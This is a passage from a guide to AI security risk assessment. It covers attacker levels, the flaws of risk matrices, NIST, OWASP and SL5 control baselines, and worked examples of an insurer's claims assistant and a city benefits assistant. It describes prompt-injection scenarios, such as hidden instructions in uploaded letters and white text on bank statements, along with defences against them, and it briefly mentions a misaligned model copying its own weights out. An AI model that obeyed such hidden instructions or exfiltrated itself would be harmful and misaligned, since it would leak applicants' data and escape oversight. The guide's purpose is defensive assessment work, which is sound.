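RAND also describes these attackers by their resources. The least resourced is one amateur with a few days and up to $1,000, and the best resourced is a group of a thousand experts with several years and up to $1 billion.

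Assets with the same protection need can face very different attackers. The file of the woman in hiding has a very high protection need, but the person most likely to want it is one man with little money, so the insurer would waste most of its money if it defended itself against states. The weights of a leading model have the same protection need, but foreign intelligence services may be after them, so a developer that prepared only for amateurs could lose them.

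Attacker levels are easier to test, because a company can hire a team with roughly the resources in the definition and see whether it gets in. They also suit model weights particularly well, because the attacker is the main thing left to specify when the asset and the security goal are always the same and the damage would be great in any case.

For most other applications, an attacker level is a poor starting point. To choose one, the assessor has to judge what the asset is worth and to whom, and so has to consider the damage anyway. The controls needed for a level also change as tools improve, since an amateur with $1,000 can do more today than in 2024. It works best to rate the damage first and then choose the attacker level.

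### Why multiplying scores can mislead

Several of these methods multiply a likelihood level by a damage level. Louis Anthony Cox's *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) shows that the resulting scores can rank a smaller risk above a larger one.

Suppose an organisation divides probability into bands of 20 percentage points and losses into bands of €2 million, and numbers the bands from 1.

| Risk | Probability | Loss | Score | Expected loss |
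|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 21% (band 2) | €2.1 million (band 2) | 2 × 2 = 4 | €0.44 million |
| B | 19% (band 1) | €5.9 million (band 3) | 1 × 3 = 3 | €1.12 million |

The organisation would deal with A first, although B has an expected loss two and a half times as large. The reason is that each band covers a wide range. For probability band i and loss band j, the expected loss in millions of euros lies between

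0.4 (i − 1)(j − 1) and 0.4 i j.

A score of 2 × 2 therefore covers expected losses from €0.4 million to €1.6 million, and a score of 1 × 3 covers those from zero to €1.2 million. The score reflects only the upper end of the range. A is near the bottom of its range, and B is near the top.

Real scales are usually worse because their bands are unequal. The company with revenue of €200 million rates losses below €400,000 as normal and losses from there up to €10 million as high. Suppose it numbers these levels 1 and 2 and divides probability into thirds, numbered 1 to 3. A 70 per cent chance of losing €300,000 then scores 3 × 1 = 3, and a 10 per cent chance of losing €9 million scores 1 × 2 = 2. The second risk scores lower, although its expected loss is €900,000 and that of the first is €210,000.

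Cox found that the errors in risk matrices are most serious when frequent events tend to be small and rare ones large. Using a matrix can then lead to worse decisions than choosing at random. Security incidents often follow this pattern. For example, a staff chatbot may leak a trivial detail every week, while a thief may copy its whole log once in ten years.

One defence of the scores is to use the product only to find the right cell in a matrix, as Anbiaee and colleagues do. In their matrix, 3 and 4 both mean medium risk, so A and B would tie. This removes that particular error, but the matrix can still rank a smaller expected loss higher. With the same bands as before, a 21 per cent chance of losing €4.1 million (an expected loss of €0.86 million) scores 6 and counts as high, while a 39 per cent chance of losing €3.9 million (an expected loss of €1.52 million) scores 4 and counts as medium.

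*A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* describes its sum of scores as a heuristic and relies mainly on counts, such as how many techniques have a feasibility score of 3 before and after an improvement. Counting is better because it doesn't assume that a 2 is twice as much as a 1. But it works only for comparing two states of a system and doesn't help a manager choose between A and B.

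A third reply is to estimate amounts instead of levels, as the law firm did. Cox's objection then no longer applies, but someone has to supply the numbers, and even wealthy organisations seldom do. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed whether the published safety policies of twelve AI companies stated a limit on acceptable risk as a probability and a severity of harm. Every company scored below 25 per cent on this point, and many used words such as "severe" without saying how to measure severity.

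A 3 × 3 matrix is good enough to separate a likely catastrophe from an unlikely nuisance, but close decisions call for a rough calculation. When two risks fall in neighbouring cells and the organisation can deal with only one, the assessor should write down a probability and a loss for each and multiply them. Both the numbers and the levels are guesses, but a colleague can challenge "19 per cent" more easily than "low". Where the loss is a life, as with the woman in hiding, no amount in euros is sensible, and management has to decide from the written scenario.

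### Harm without an attacker

Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, raises the more basic objection that security scores are the wrong tool for assessing much of the harm that AI does. Threat modelling is designed to protect a system from its surroundings, not the surroundings from the system. Common scoring schemes such as CVSS, which rates software vulnerabilities, measure how severe a weakness is and how likely someone is to exploit it. Khlaaf adds that the literature criticises such scores as subjective and lacking in academic rigour.

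Suppose the claims assistant suggests lower payments to people who write poor German, because officers did the same in the old claims the insurer used to train it. Nobody has attacked the assistant, and it behaves as it was trained to. There is no vulnerability to score, so a list of threats sorted by CVSS score would omit this harm.

Khlaaf proposes starting with a description of the conditions under which a system is meant to work. The idea comes from automated driving, where a car may be safe on a motorway in clear weather but unsafe in a city. For an AI application, the description covers the field of use, the people involved, the groups the law protects against discrimination, and the assets. The assessor then looks for hazards under these conditions, including security threats and hazards that involve no attacker.

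The objection is right about vulnerability scores, and it is a good reason not to present a security assessment as proof that an application is harmless. It is weaker against the protection need, which rates damage rather than software weaknesses. Cox's criticism also applies to Khlaaf's alternative, which likewise ranks hazards by the product of probability and severity. Khlaaf considers determining the probability that an AI system will fail an open problem, and leaves the likelihood of each harm to future research.

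## From protection needs to requirements and controls

The insurer now knows that a claimant could use a hidden instruction to obtain another claimant's address. If it buys a control before anyone has stated what the control must achieve, nobody can tell later whether the money was well spent. The assessor therefore derives a requirement from the security goal, chooses a control to meet it, and then gathers evidence that the control works.

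### One chain from goal to evidence

| Step | For the claims assistant |
|---|---|
| Security goal | No content of a claim file reaches anyone except the officers assigned to that claim and their supervisor |
| Protection need | Very high for confidentiality, because some claimants are hiding from a violent former partner |
| Threat | The former partner uploads a letter with a hidden instruction, and the assistant looks up the woman's address and e-mails it to him |
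| Requirement 1 | A search returns only documents that the logged-in officer may see |
| Requirement 2 | The assistant cannot send a message to any address outside the company |
| Control for 1 | The search program takes the officer's identity from the login and removes all other claims before the model receives any text |
| Control for 2 | The mail server rejects outside addresses when a message comes from the assistant's account |
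| Evidence | A description of both rules, a report on attempts to break them, and a monthly check that nobody has changed them |
| Residual risk | One officer handles both claims, the assistant puts the address into a draft reply to the man, and she sends it without noticing |

The second requirement is necessary because the first fails if the same officer handles both claims. Even with both in place, information can still leak through the draft reply. The head of the claims department can accept that risk by name or close the gap, for example by denying the assistant access to the files of people in hiding.

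Neither requirement prescribes a method. The insurer could also meet the second by removing the assistant's mail account, and the same test would show whether that had worked.

Suppose a tester runs 300 searches for people outside an officer's queue and finds nothing. If each search failed independently with probability p, the chance of seeing no failure would be

(1 − p)³⁰⁰,

which drops below 5 per cent once p exceeds about 1 per cent. The tester can therefore rule out a failure rate above 1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, but only for searches like the ones in the test. For the search rule this is no great problem, because the tester can also read the rule and see that it treats every name alike. A requirement such as "the model ignores hidden instructions" has no such rule behind it, and 300 successful tests are weak evidence about wording that an attacker has yet to invent. It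 is better to word requirements so that ordinary software, outside the model, can enforce them.

### Deriving the requirements from the application

The Fraunhofer catalogue by Poretschkin and colleagues bases the whole assessment on the application itself. The assessor first breaks the risks down into measurable criteria, then works from the individual measures up to an overall judgement. For example, the insurer's text recognition program also reads the sums on repair bills, and a dishonest garage might print a faint pattern on its bills that makes the program read €900 as €2,900.

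**Risk analysis.** In each dimension that needs examining, the assessor identifies the risks that matter for the application. The catalogue lists typical risks, but developers and assessors have to look for others too. Manipulated bills come under "robustness", which belongs to the reliability dimension, while leaks of trade secrets come under data protection. A full security assessment therefore has to cover at least three of the six dimensions, not just the one called "safety and security".

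An objective describes the circumstances in which the remaining risk is acceptable and, if possible, outlines how to achieve them. An objective for the bills might be "Manipulated bills cost us no more than €10,000 a year, because a second check catches most of them."

**Criteria.** The assessor chooses a metric and a target interval and justifies both. The catalogue contains no formula for the target, but the insurer can work one out. If it expects N manipulated bills a year, loses c on each one that gets through, and can tolerate a yearly loss of L, the share e that gets through must satisfy

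e ≤ L / (N · c).

If there are 500 such bills, each could lead to a loss of €2,000, and the tolerable total loss is €10,000, then the target interval is 0 to 1 per cent. Where a number makes no sense, Poretschkin and colleagues accept a criterion expressed in words.

Poretschkin and colleagues sort measures by whether they take effect in the data, in the AI component (the model and the processing directly before and after it), in the embedding (the surrounding software) or in operation. The type of measure determines what proof the owner has to supply.

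| Place | Possible measure for the repair bills | Proof |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Add manipulated bills to the training data | Documentation and test report |
| AI component | Choose a model that reports how sure it is of each figure | Documentation and test report |
| Embedding | Compare the figure with the sum that the garage typed into the online form | Test report |
| Operation | Have officers compare 200 bills a month with the stored figures | Description of the process |

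Documentation must let a competent outsider understand why a measure works. A test report must cover the test data and set-up as well as the results. A process description sets out the steps staff will follow. The owner can write it before the application goes live, so an application can pass the assessment before anyone uses it. Poretschkin and colleagues add that an assessment during operation should also check whether staff follow the process and whether it works.

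**Overall judgement.** Suppose the test shows that 1.5 per cent of manipulated bills get through, when the limit is 1 per cent. The assessor records the discrepancy, but the application does not automatically fail. The assessor weighs it against the protection need in a summary for the whole dimension, and it then feeds into a final comparison of all six dimensions.

That comparison is necessary because a measure that helps in one dimension can harm another. If the insurer tells garages exactly why it rejected a bill, it becomes more transparent, but dishonest garages learn what to change. Poretschkin and colleagues accept a gap if it stays within reasonable limits and the owner can plausibly show that such a trade-off makes it unavoidable. The insurer could hardly argue this for its 1.5 per cent, because its officers could check more bills by hand.

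### Why the catalogue sets no universal thresholds

Poretschkin and colleagues want their catalogue to suit every kind of AI application, but a fixed minimum would be too lax for some and needlessly strict for others. They compare a program that suggests how to complete a handwritten word with one that verifies signatures on contracts. In the formula above, c is close to zero for a wrong suggestion but may be very large for accepting a forged signature, so an error rate that is harmless in the first program can do great harm in the second.

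They also don't expect an owner to take every measure in the catalogue, which would seldom be feasible or proportionate. The chosen measures only have to be sufficient together. In their view, nobody can draw up a complete list for AI, because the threats and the possible measures keep changing.

Because owners set the target themselves, they can choose one that the application already meets. Requiring them to justify the target helps if the person reading the justification knows the field, but it is safer to fix the target before the first test. A pass is also less useful to buyers, since two similar products can pass with very different targets.

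The catalogue also fits some newer applications poorly, because Poretschkin and colleagues generally assume that an application has one AI component. Assessors can examine several components separately, but the catalogue does not cover how they interact. In the claims assistant, the text recognition program may read a hidden instruction correctly and pass it to a language model that follows it. Each component would pass a test of its own task, so the assessor has to add a test of the two together.

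### Starting from a baseline

The second route starts from controls that others have already chosen. NIST publishes a large catalogue of controls, SP 800-53, and NIST's *Control Baselines for Information Systems and Organizations* selects three sets from it, for low-, moderate- and high-impact systems. Federal agencies must start from these sets, and other organisations may use them. Many controls in the catalogue belong to none of the three and are meant for organisations that need more than these sets provide.

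NIST calls a baseline a starting point, because an organisation is supposed to adjust it. This is known as tailoring. Pillitteri and Vassilev (2025), in *Learn about the New NIST SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI*, list several ways of doing it:

- *Scoping* means deciding where a control applies. The insurer need not put a lock on a server room if it rents all its servers.
- *Compensating controls* replace a control that does not suit the system with another that achieves much the same.
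- *Parameter values* fill in blanks that NIST has left open, such as how often to scan for vulnerabilities.
- *Additional specification* explains how to carry out a control in a particular setting.

An organisation should also add controls when its situation differs from the one NIST had in mind. For its baselines, NIST assumes networked systems with several users, some of whom are not allowed to see everything, which describes the claims assistant well. But it does not assume disloyal insiders, or attackers with the skill and patience to stay in a network for a long time. A claims officer who is friends with the violent former partner is an insider, so the insurer has to add a control for this threat, such as an alert when an officer opens a protected file without an obvious reason.

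NIST also assumes that an organisation has the staff and money to implement the controls, but concedes that municipalities, first responders and small businesses may not. For example, a town with two IT employees could select the moderate baseline quickly but lack the staff to implement all of it.

With an overlay, one group tailors a baseline to a particular kind of system and publishes the result, so that hundreds of organisations don't each have to repeat the work. Any group with a common interest can write an overlay.

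### NIST's overlays for AI

On 14 August 2025, NIST released a concept paper for COSAiS, its project to develop a series of overlays for AI systems (NIST, 2025). NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* describes five kinds of use: generative AI, predictive AI, single-agent systems, multi-agent systems, and AI development. Predictive AI here means programs that forecast or classify, for example to sort job applications or decide on loans.

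Pillitteri and Vassilev presented the method a month later. An organisation picks the use case, assesses its risks, selects and tailors controls, and compares them with those it already has. As an example, they listed eleven controls against model poisoning, including least privilege, software integrity checks and supplier checks. They expect the controls for AI to be largely the same as for other software. Most of the organisation's work is therefore in the last step, when it checks whether its existing controls cover the AI components. A company may check the integrity of every program on its servers but overlook the file that contains the model's weights.

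The first detailed text followed in January 2026, when NIST (2026) issued an annotated outline of the overlay for predictive AI. Its authors started from the attacks in NIST's own taxonomy of adversarial machine learning and looked for controls that counter them. They use two workflows as examples: predicting when machines will need repair, and screening job applicants. Among the controls are these:

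- *Least privilege (AC-06).* Every person, service and AI agent gets only the access needed for the task. Organisations consider giving each training process and each running model an identity of its own, instead of a shared account.
- *Vulnerability scanning (RA-05).* The organisation scans when it first deploys the system, after every significant change to the model or its data processing, and otherwise at intervals that depend on the risk.
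- *Preventing exfiltration (SC-07(10)).* The organisation protects the model and its training data from leaking through ordinary use, and tests for such leaks more or less often depending on how sensitive the data are.
- *Quality metrics (SA-15(01)).* The organisation sets its own minimum values, for example for resistance to known attacks, and does not deploy a model that misses them.

The last of these lets the organisation set the number, as the Fraunhofer catalogue does. An assessor who uses a baseline doesn't have to choose the controls, but still has to decide what result is good enough.

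The outline describes eleven controls in detail. Five of them are already in the moderate baseline, so an agency that uses that baseline would add six controls and get advice on the five it already has. NIST proposes a value only for the scanning control and doesn't change the wording of any control. The rest is explanation, which is still useful because an administrator who reads "least privilege" may not think of an AI agent as something that needs restricting. NIST also names nearly fifty further candidates, including output filtering and differential privacy.

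All this assumes a system with moderate impact. The claims assistant has a very high need for confidentiality, so the overlay alone would be too weak. The insurer would have to start from the high baseline and add the AI controls to it. NIST asked for comments on the assumption and intends to revisit it.

The project is behind schedule. NIST originally wanted to publish a first draft for comment early in the fiscal year that began in October 2025. The January outline postponed it to the third fiscal quarter, which ended in June 2026. On 20 October 2026, the project's page still listed the outline but no public draft. NIST plans to complete the series in 2027 if it has the resources.

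On the same day, NIST renamed the project COSIS, according to its *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*. An executive order of 29 September 2026 requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI". The content of the overlays has not changed, and older documents keep the old name, so a search for them should include both names. The new abbreviation could be confused with the "SI" in SP 800-53, which has long stood for "System and Information Integrity". A control such as SI-07 applies to payroll software as much as to AI.

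### Verification levels and the highest need

OWASP, an open community of software security specialists, has published the *Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard* (AISVS) for testers. Version 1.0 contains 191 requirements in twelve chapters, from training data to monitoring. Each requirement has one of three levels. Level 1 is for every AI application, including internal tools. Level 2 is for customer-facing systems and those that process personal data, and OWASP recommends at least this level for most systems in production. Level 3 is for critical infrastructure, valuable targets and regulated industries.

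OWASP deliberately leaves out a method for assessing risk, so an organisation has to choose its level using protection needs or something similar. Read literally, the level descriptions would put an insurer's canteen chatbot at level 3, because insurance is a regulated industry. But the protection need ratings put the chatbot at level 1 and the claims assistant at level 3.

The chapter on agents in *OWASP AISVS 1.0* (Beard) covers much of what the claims assistant lacks. It mentions human approval for high-impact actions, isolation of tools, permission checks while the agent is running, and a way to shut the agent down. But a tester can answer yes to some requirements without learning much. One is that agents renew their login credentials "on a defined schedule", which could mean once every ten years. As with NIST's open parameters, the organisation has to supply a sensible value. The OWASP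 GenAI Security Project (2026) announced a separate Agent Control Standard in September.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a draft overlay on SP 800-53 for developers of the most capable models. SL5 is the highest of RAND's five security levels and is meant to stop the top-priority operations of the leading state hackers. Version 0.1, from March 2026, concentrates on measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings, chips and staff vetting, so that by 2028 or 2029 a developer could reach SL5 within six months of deciding to.

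The developer would work on a network with no outside connection and keep the weights there in enclaves, each in a single building, where only tested and signed code may run. Links between sites would pass through two encryption devices from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one does not expose the traffic. Thiergart and colleagues also regard a misaligned model that tries to copy itself out as a kind of insider, but this version has no measures specifically against this.

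The draft contains only what SL5 adds or changes, so most controls from existing high-security baselines are also needed. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether a private company can vet its employees well enough without government help.

### Cost, completeness and fit

| Approach | Cost to the organisation | What it can miss | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraunhofer catalogue | High: every target needs its own reasons | Risks the assessor does not think of, and interactions between AI components | Unusual applications with a medium or high need |
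| NIST baseline with an AI overlay | Low to select, often high to implement | Threats outside NIST's assumptions; most AI overlays do not exist yet | Organisations that already use SP 800-53 |
| OWASP AISVS | Moderate: 191 requirements at most | Whether the chosen values are strict enough | Design reviews, tests and purchasing |
| SL5 standard | Extreme, including special buildings | Most ordinary controls, which it presupposes | A few developers of leading models |

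Suppose a company has 40 AI applications, five of them with high protection needs. Tailoring a baseline takes two working days per application, and deriving everything from scratch takes 30. For all 40 applications, tailoring the baseline would take 80 days and full derivation would take 1,200. If the company tailors the baseline for all 40 and adds a full derivation for the five, the work takes 230 days.

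The mixed procedure is also better because the two routes tend to miss different things. An assessor who starts from the application may forget something routine, such as backups, which any baseline includes. But a baseline is written without knowledge of details specific to one application, such as the addresses of people in hiding in an insurer's files.

Either way, the work should begin before the application exists. Many AISVS questions concern the application's architecture, which is expensive to change after deployment, according to Blueinfy's *Building Secure AI Systems Starts Before the First Prompt* (2026), an article by two security consultants. They report fewer redesigns among clients who answered the questions early, but give no figures.

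### Whether a control lowers the risk as much as expected

Catalogues list controls against a risk but rarely state how much each one reduces it. Pillitteri and Vassilev list eleven controls against model poisoning without estimating the effect of any of them. The rule-based method in *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* does give a number, and it scores an attack's feasibility as 0 when the defences are strong enough. That score is hard to justify if one of the defences is a filter for malicious text, because such a filter can miss attacks.

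Combining controls can also disappoint. Suppose one filter misses 10 per cent of malicious letters, and so does another. It is tempting to multiply the two and expect that only 1 per cent get past both. That is correct only if the filters make their mistakes independently. If q₁ and q₂ are the shares that each filter misses, the share q that gets past both can lie anywhere in the range

max(0, q₁ + q₂ − 1) ≤ q ≤ min(q₁, q₂),

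which here means between 0 and 10 per cent. Two filters that learned from similar examples will tend to miss the same letters, and the second then adds little.

Even a correct figure applies only to the letters in the test. An attacker can change a letter until it gets through, and defences against prompt injection often fail against attackers who adapt in this way. Thiergart and colleagues consider even the best available detection of such content insufficient against sophisticated adversaries, and they are not sure the necessary breakthroughs will come.

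High protection needs therefore call for limits on what the application can do. If the filter in front of the claims assistant fails, the mail server still prevents the assistant from emailing the woman's address outside the company. A filter is still useful because it stops careless attempts and can alert staff to others. It may be enough for an application with normal protection needs, but it should not be the only control that keeps a stranger's letter from exposing a file that could get someone killed.

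The SL5 draft applies the same principle to model weights by physically restricting how fast data can leave an enclave. Copying a file of S bits over a link that carries B bits per second takes at least

t = S / B.

Suppose the weights fill one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits, and the link carries one million bits per second. A thief who had defeated every other control would need 8 million seconds, about 93 days, to copy them and would have to stay unnoticed throughout. The limit also inconveniences the owner, who has to move larger amounts of data on encrypted disks. Thiergart and colleagues concede that training a model across several sites may become infeasible. Limits on permissions usually cause similar inconvenience. The insurer's officers, for example, have to send their own e-mails again.

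There is little direct evidence on whether choosing requirements by protection need makes AI applications safer. The closest is an October 2026 experiment reported in *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (Farinha, 2026). Farinha gave security requirements to AI models that write software. A program selected the requirements from a manual, based on the task and a risk level. Farinha compared the resulting code with code written without the requirements on two collections of tasks: DualGauge, in which a language model judges the test results, and BaxBench, which attacks the finished program with real exploits.

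| Result | Without requirements | With requirements |
|---|---|---|
| DualGauge: passed all security tests | 26 of 59 | 46 of 59 |
| DualGauge: passed all functional tests | 25 of 59 | 20 of 59 |
| DualGauge: passed both | 12 of 59 | 18 of 59 |
| BaxBench, models called directly: worked | 26 of 28 | 21 of 28 |
| BaxBench, models called directly: worked and resisted every exploit | 17 of 28 | 18 of 28 |

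The code became clearly more secure on DualGauge, but the number of programs that were both secure and fully working rose too little on either collection to rule out chance. This was partly because the code had become stricter than the tests. One program required passwords of at least eight characters, while the test used a five-character password to log in. Other failures were plain mistakes, such as a check that rejected every valid input.

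The experiment is only indirect evidence for protection needs. The models wrote ordinary software, and nobody tested whether an AI application withstood prompt injection or poisoning. Farinha also assigned every task the middle of three risk levels, so the results do not show whether stricter requirements for riskier programs are worth the extra effort. He wrote the manual himself, no outside expert has reviewed its content, and each model had one attempt per task.

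Even a long list of requirements can omit a relevant weakness. In one BaxBench task, the program supplied 41 requirements, but none dealt with text patterns that take extremely long to process. The resulting code failed the test for that weakness, as did the code written without requirements, but a prompt that named the weakness produced code that passed. In two DualGauge tasks, the code did not run during the test, yet the judging model read it and passed it on every security test. An auditor could make the same mistake by reading the insurer's description of its mail block without trying to send a message.

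## A worked assessment: an assistant in a benefits office

The benefits office in this example is invented. It serves a medium-sized city and rents a language model from a hosting company. The assistant reads an applicant's file, looks up the rules and drafts a decision. A clerk then approves the draft or changes it.

Real authorities use similar tools. *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025), from Britain's interior ministry, the Home Office, covers pilots of two programs, one that summarises asylum interviews and another that searches country information. Nevada's employment agency chose a Google-run tool for unemployment benefit appeals, but the rollout took longer than planned because the tool was not accurate enough, according to The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical*. The German city of Heilbronn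 has been testing AI software in its immigration office since October 2026, according to Pforzheimer-Zeitung's *Heilbronner Ausländerbehörde testet KI* (2026).

### The facts

According to the *KI-Guide* (2025), a planning guide from Germany's digital ministry (BMDS), authorities should establish early who will use a system, whom it will affect, what data it needs and how independently it should work. The answers for the invented office follow.

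| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Users | 20 clerks, who each spend seven hours a day on decisions |
| People affected | Applicants and their families |
| Data | 40,000 files, some with medical data; 300 belong to refugees and name relatives who still live in the country they fled |
| Workload | 200 decisions a day, 50 of them refusals; the average benefit is €600 a month |
| Time per decision | 60 minutes by hand, 40 with the assistant |
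| If the assistant fails | Clerks can work by hand for one week |
| Independence | The assistant only drafts; letters and payments go out when a clerk approves |
| Existing check | The accounts department compares payments with files once a month |
| Limits for financial loss | High from €100,000, very high from €5 million |

Saving a third of the time is optimistic. In the Home Office pilot, staff with the summarising tool read transcripts 32 per cent faster, but reading is only part of making a decision, and staff logged the times themselves.

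### Assets and goals

The files are the most sensitive asset. The office also has to protect the collection of rules, the drafts, the logs, the clerks' accounts and the permission to release payments.

| Goal | Wording | Main assets |
|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | Nobody learns the content of a file except the applicant, the assigned clerk and the clerk's supervisor | Files, logs, accounts |
| Integrity | Applicants influence a draft only through information that the clerk can also see, and only the legal department changes the rules | Rules, drafts, payment permission |
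| Availability | The office makes urgent payments on the day of the application and is never without the assistant for more than five working days | Model service, files, rules |

The integrity goal does not cover forged bank statements. They are ordinary benefit fraud, which can deceive a clerk as easily as a model, and the office had to deal with them before it had an assistant.

### Rating the assistant while a clerk approves

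The assessor can start from "benefits processing", an application in BSI's fictitious agency. BSI rates its confidentiality as high and its integrity and availability as normal. However, the agency appears to pay these benefits to its own 150 employees, who also draw a salary, while many of the city's applicants have no other income. The assessor therefore has to check whether each of BSI's reasons holds for the city before adopting the rating.

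**Confidentiality** is rated high in BSI's example because the data may include illnesses and medical test results, whose disclosure could seriously harm the people concerned. The same applies to the city's files. A leak of all 40,000 would also damage the city's reputation. The assessor rates that damage as high too, but no higher, because residents can't take their applications elsewhere and the city would continue to exist.

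**Availability** has a normal protection need in BSI's example because staff can work by hand for up to a week. In the city, 200 applications come in each day, and 20 clerks working by hand complete 140 decisions, so 300 applicants are waiting after five days. Once the assistant is back, the clerks can complete 210 decisions a day, ten more than come in, and need 30 working days to clear the backlog.

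Late decisions affect people's ability to meet basic needs, according to an account of the Nevada project published by NASCIO (2025), an association of US state technology chiefs. The city's clerks deal with urgent cases first, so the assessor accepts one such week and rates availability as normal. An office with a backlog might not be able to accept it. In Stuttgart, for example, thousands of households were waiting for housing benefit decisions (Stuttgarter Zeitung, *Stuttgart ordnet Behörde neu*).

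**Integrity** is the hardest to rate. BSI justifies a "normal" rating by saying that staff detect errors quickly and can correct the data later. In the city's benefits office, a clerk sees every draft, but people tend to trust automated output and discount evidence against it, which psychologists call automation bias. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the strength of this bias seems to depend on the task, the interface and who is accountable.

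In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) tested 125 caseworkers from non-profit organisations in Los Angeles on the rules for food assistance. Each answered 45 multiple-choice questions, and 94 of them saw a suggestion from a simulated chatbot with each question. Caseworkers without a chatbot got 49 per cent right. Those whose chatbot was at least 96 per cent accurate scored 27 percentage points higher. But on easy questions, a wrong suggestion cut caseworkers' accuracy by two-thirds.

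Municipal clerks specialise in fewer programmes and can consult the file, so they may do better. To be cautious, suppose they would decide 90 per cent of routine cases correctly on their own and a wrong draft cuts this by two-thirds. They then catch 30 per cent of wrong drafts. If tampering affects n drafts and clerks catch each one independently with probability c, the chance that somebody notices is

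1 − (1 − c)ⁿ.

If somebody falsifies an income limit in the rules and this spoils ten drafts a day, the chance of detecting it on the first day is about 97 per cent. If an applicant manipulates a single draft, the chance is only 30 per cent. The office is therefore likely to detect large-scale tampering quickly. Tampering that it misses usually affects a single case, which it can correct after an objection or at the next review. On this reasoning, the protection need for integrity is normal.

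The reasoning depends on clerks reporting wrong drafts instead of quietly correcting them. It also fails if something such as overwork makes all the clerks miss the same errors. In New Zealand, the social ministry wrongly suspended benefits after a hurried law change, according to *Rushed law changes, and automated decision-making on top of job cuts* (2026) by the Public Service Association, a trade union that blames job cuts. People made these mistakes, not AI, so involving many people does not by itself protect applicants.

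### Passing the ratings on

Under the inheritance rules, each part takes the highest rating of whatever depends on it.

| Part | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model service | High | Normal | Normal | It processes text from every file |
| Search index of files | High | Normal | Normal | An attacker can turn much of it back into text |
| Search index of rules | Normal | Normal | Normal | The rules are public |
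| Logs | High | Normal | Normal | They contain passages from the files |
| Clerk's account | High | High | Normal | It opens files and releases payments |

The clerk's account has a higher integrity rating than the assistant because it can release payments. A thief who used the account to approve ten false claims a day at €600 each would have taken €120,000 by the time the accounts department did its monthly check. The assistant's normal rating also depends on the clerk checking its work, and whoever controls the account controls that check.

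BSI allows a lower confidentiality rating for a computer that can call up only non-critical data from a confidential database. The reception desk's computers could get this lower rating if they show only whether an application has arrived. The clerks' computers can't, because clerks need the medical reports.

### Three threats and what to do about them

Because confidentiality is rated high, the assessor needs to do a threat analysis. The assessor selects three threats to analyse: a hidden instruction, a stolen account and the theft of requests that the hosting company has stored.

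| Step | Hidden instruction | Stolen account | Stored requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat | An applicant adds white text to a bank statement, and the assistant reports an income of €400 instead of €1,900 | A thief tricks a clerk into revealing a password and copies files | An intruder at the hosting company reads old requests that contain medical reports |
| Requirement | The benefit depends only on figures that the clerk has confirmed on the original page | One account can open at most 40 files a day | The company keeps no request or answer once it has delivered the answer |
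| Control | The screen shows each figure beside an image of the page, and an ordinary program calculates the benefit after the clerk has confirmed them all | The file server counts the files, blocks the account and alerts the supervisor | The company switches off its logging, and the office keeps its own encrypted log |
| Evidence | A report on 50 test documents with hidden text, and a review of the calculation program | A monthly attempt to open a 41st file | The contract, the settings, and an auditor's search for an invented diagnosis that a tester sent |
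| Residual risk | The hidden text makes the assistant omit a second bank account, and the clerk doesn't look for it | The thief reads 40 files a day until somebody reacts | The service has to process readable text, so an intruder who is there at the time can see it |

The head of the office has to accept the risks in the last row by name or pay for more protection.

A filter for malicious text might miss the hidden instruction. The page image works even if the model obeys the hidden text, because it still shows €1,900.

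It also makes checking easier. Some Home Office staff saved little time because the summaries did not show where in the transcript a statement came from. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) reviews experiments in which explanations made people rely too much on AI, but reduced this overreliance when checking the answer was easy compared with solving the task alone.

However, the image adds time to each case. If confirming the figures takes two minutes per case, the clerks can complete exactly 200 decisions a day instead of 210, which leaves no spare time to clear a backlog after an outage. The office would then have to plan overtime or tolerate only shorter outages.

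The limit of 40 files is ample for a clerk, who decides about ten cases a day. A thief with one stolen account would need 1,000 working days to copy every file.

Nevada's arrangements are similar to those in the last column. Gizmodo reported that the contract gives Google no access to personally identifiable information from appeals hearings and bars it from using confidential data for other purposes. According to Ground News, a news aggregator, the state also controls the encryption keys. These keys protect stored data but not text the model is processing.

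The office could check for gaps using BSI's criteria catalogue for generative AI in public administration. *New BSI Criteria Catalogues* (2025), an article by the consultancy usd, says the catalogue is non-binding and sets no thresholds, so the office would still have to choose its own figures, such as the 40 files.

### The same assistant without a clerk

Now suppose the assistant may send letters and trigger payments without a clerk. Authorities often extend such systems in stages. For example, Germany's employment agency, the Bundesagentur für Arbeit, introduced a telephone assistant in September 2026 that takes customer numbers and, in four states, answers standard questions. The agency plans to have it give individual answers from the caller's electronic file, according to *Mehr Service und kürzere Wartezeiten* (2026). Each stage can change the potential damage, even if the model stays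 the same.

| Goal | Earlier reason | What happens to it | New rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | Disclosure could do applicants serious harm | It still holds | High, as before |
| Integrity | Clerks notice large-scale tampering quickly | It collapses, because no clerk sees the drafts | High instead of normal |
| Availability | Clerks can work by hand for a week | It holds only while there are enough clerks | Normal at first, high once the office reassigns most of them |

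The office can now send someone a letter containing another person's diagnosis without anyone reading it first. That makes a leak more likely but no more harmful, so it belongs in the threat analysis and does not change the confidentiality rating.

For integrity, c in the formula above is now zero, so the chance that a clerk notices is also zero, however many decisions are wrong. Applicants would be the first to notice, and those who receive too much money have little reason to complain. An attacker who controlled the assistant could trigger €120,000 in false payments on an ordinary day and €2.4 million before the monthly check.

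The rating would stay high even without the payment permission, because a hijacked assistant could still send confidential files to an outsider. The model service and both search indexes inherit the high integrity rating. This affects the rules most, because they were previously rated normal for everything and now need protection against any unauthorised change.

The logs' integrity rating also rises to high, because they are now the only record of how the assistant reached a decision.

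The new ratings call for additional controls.

| Control | What it protects against | Staff time per day |
|---|---|---|
| A clerk still decides every refusal | People losing their income without anyone having looked at the case | 33 hours |
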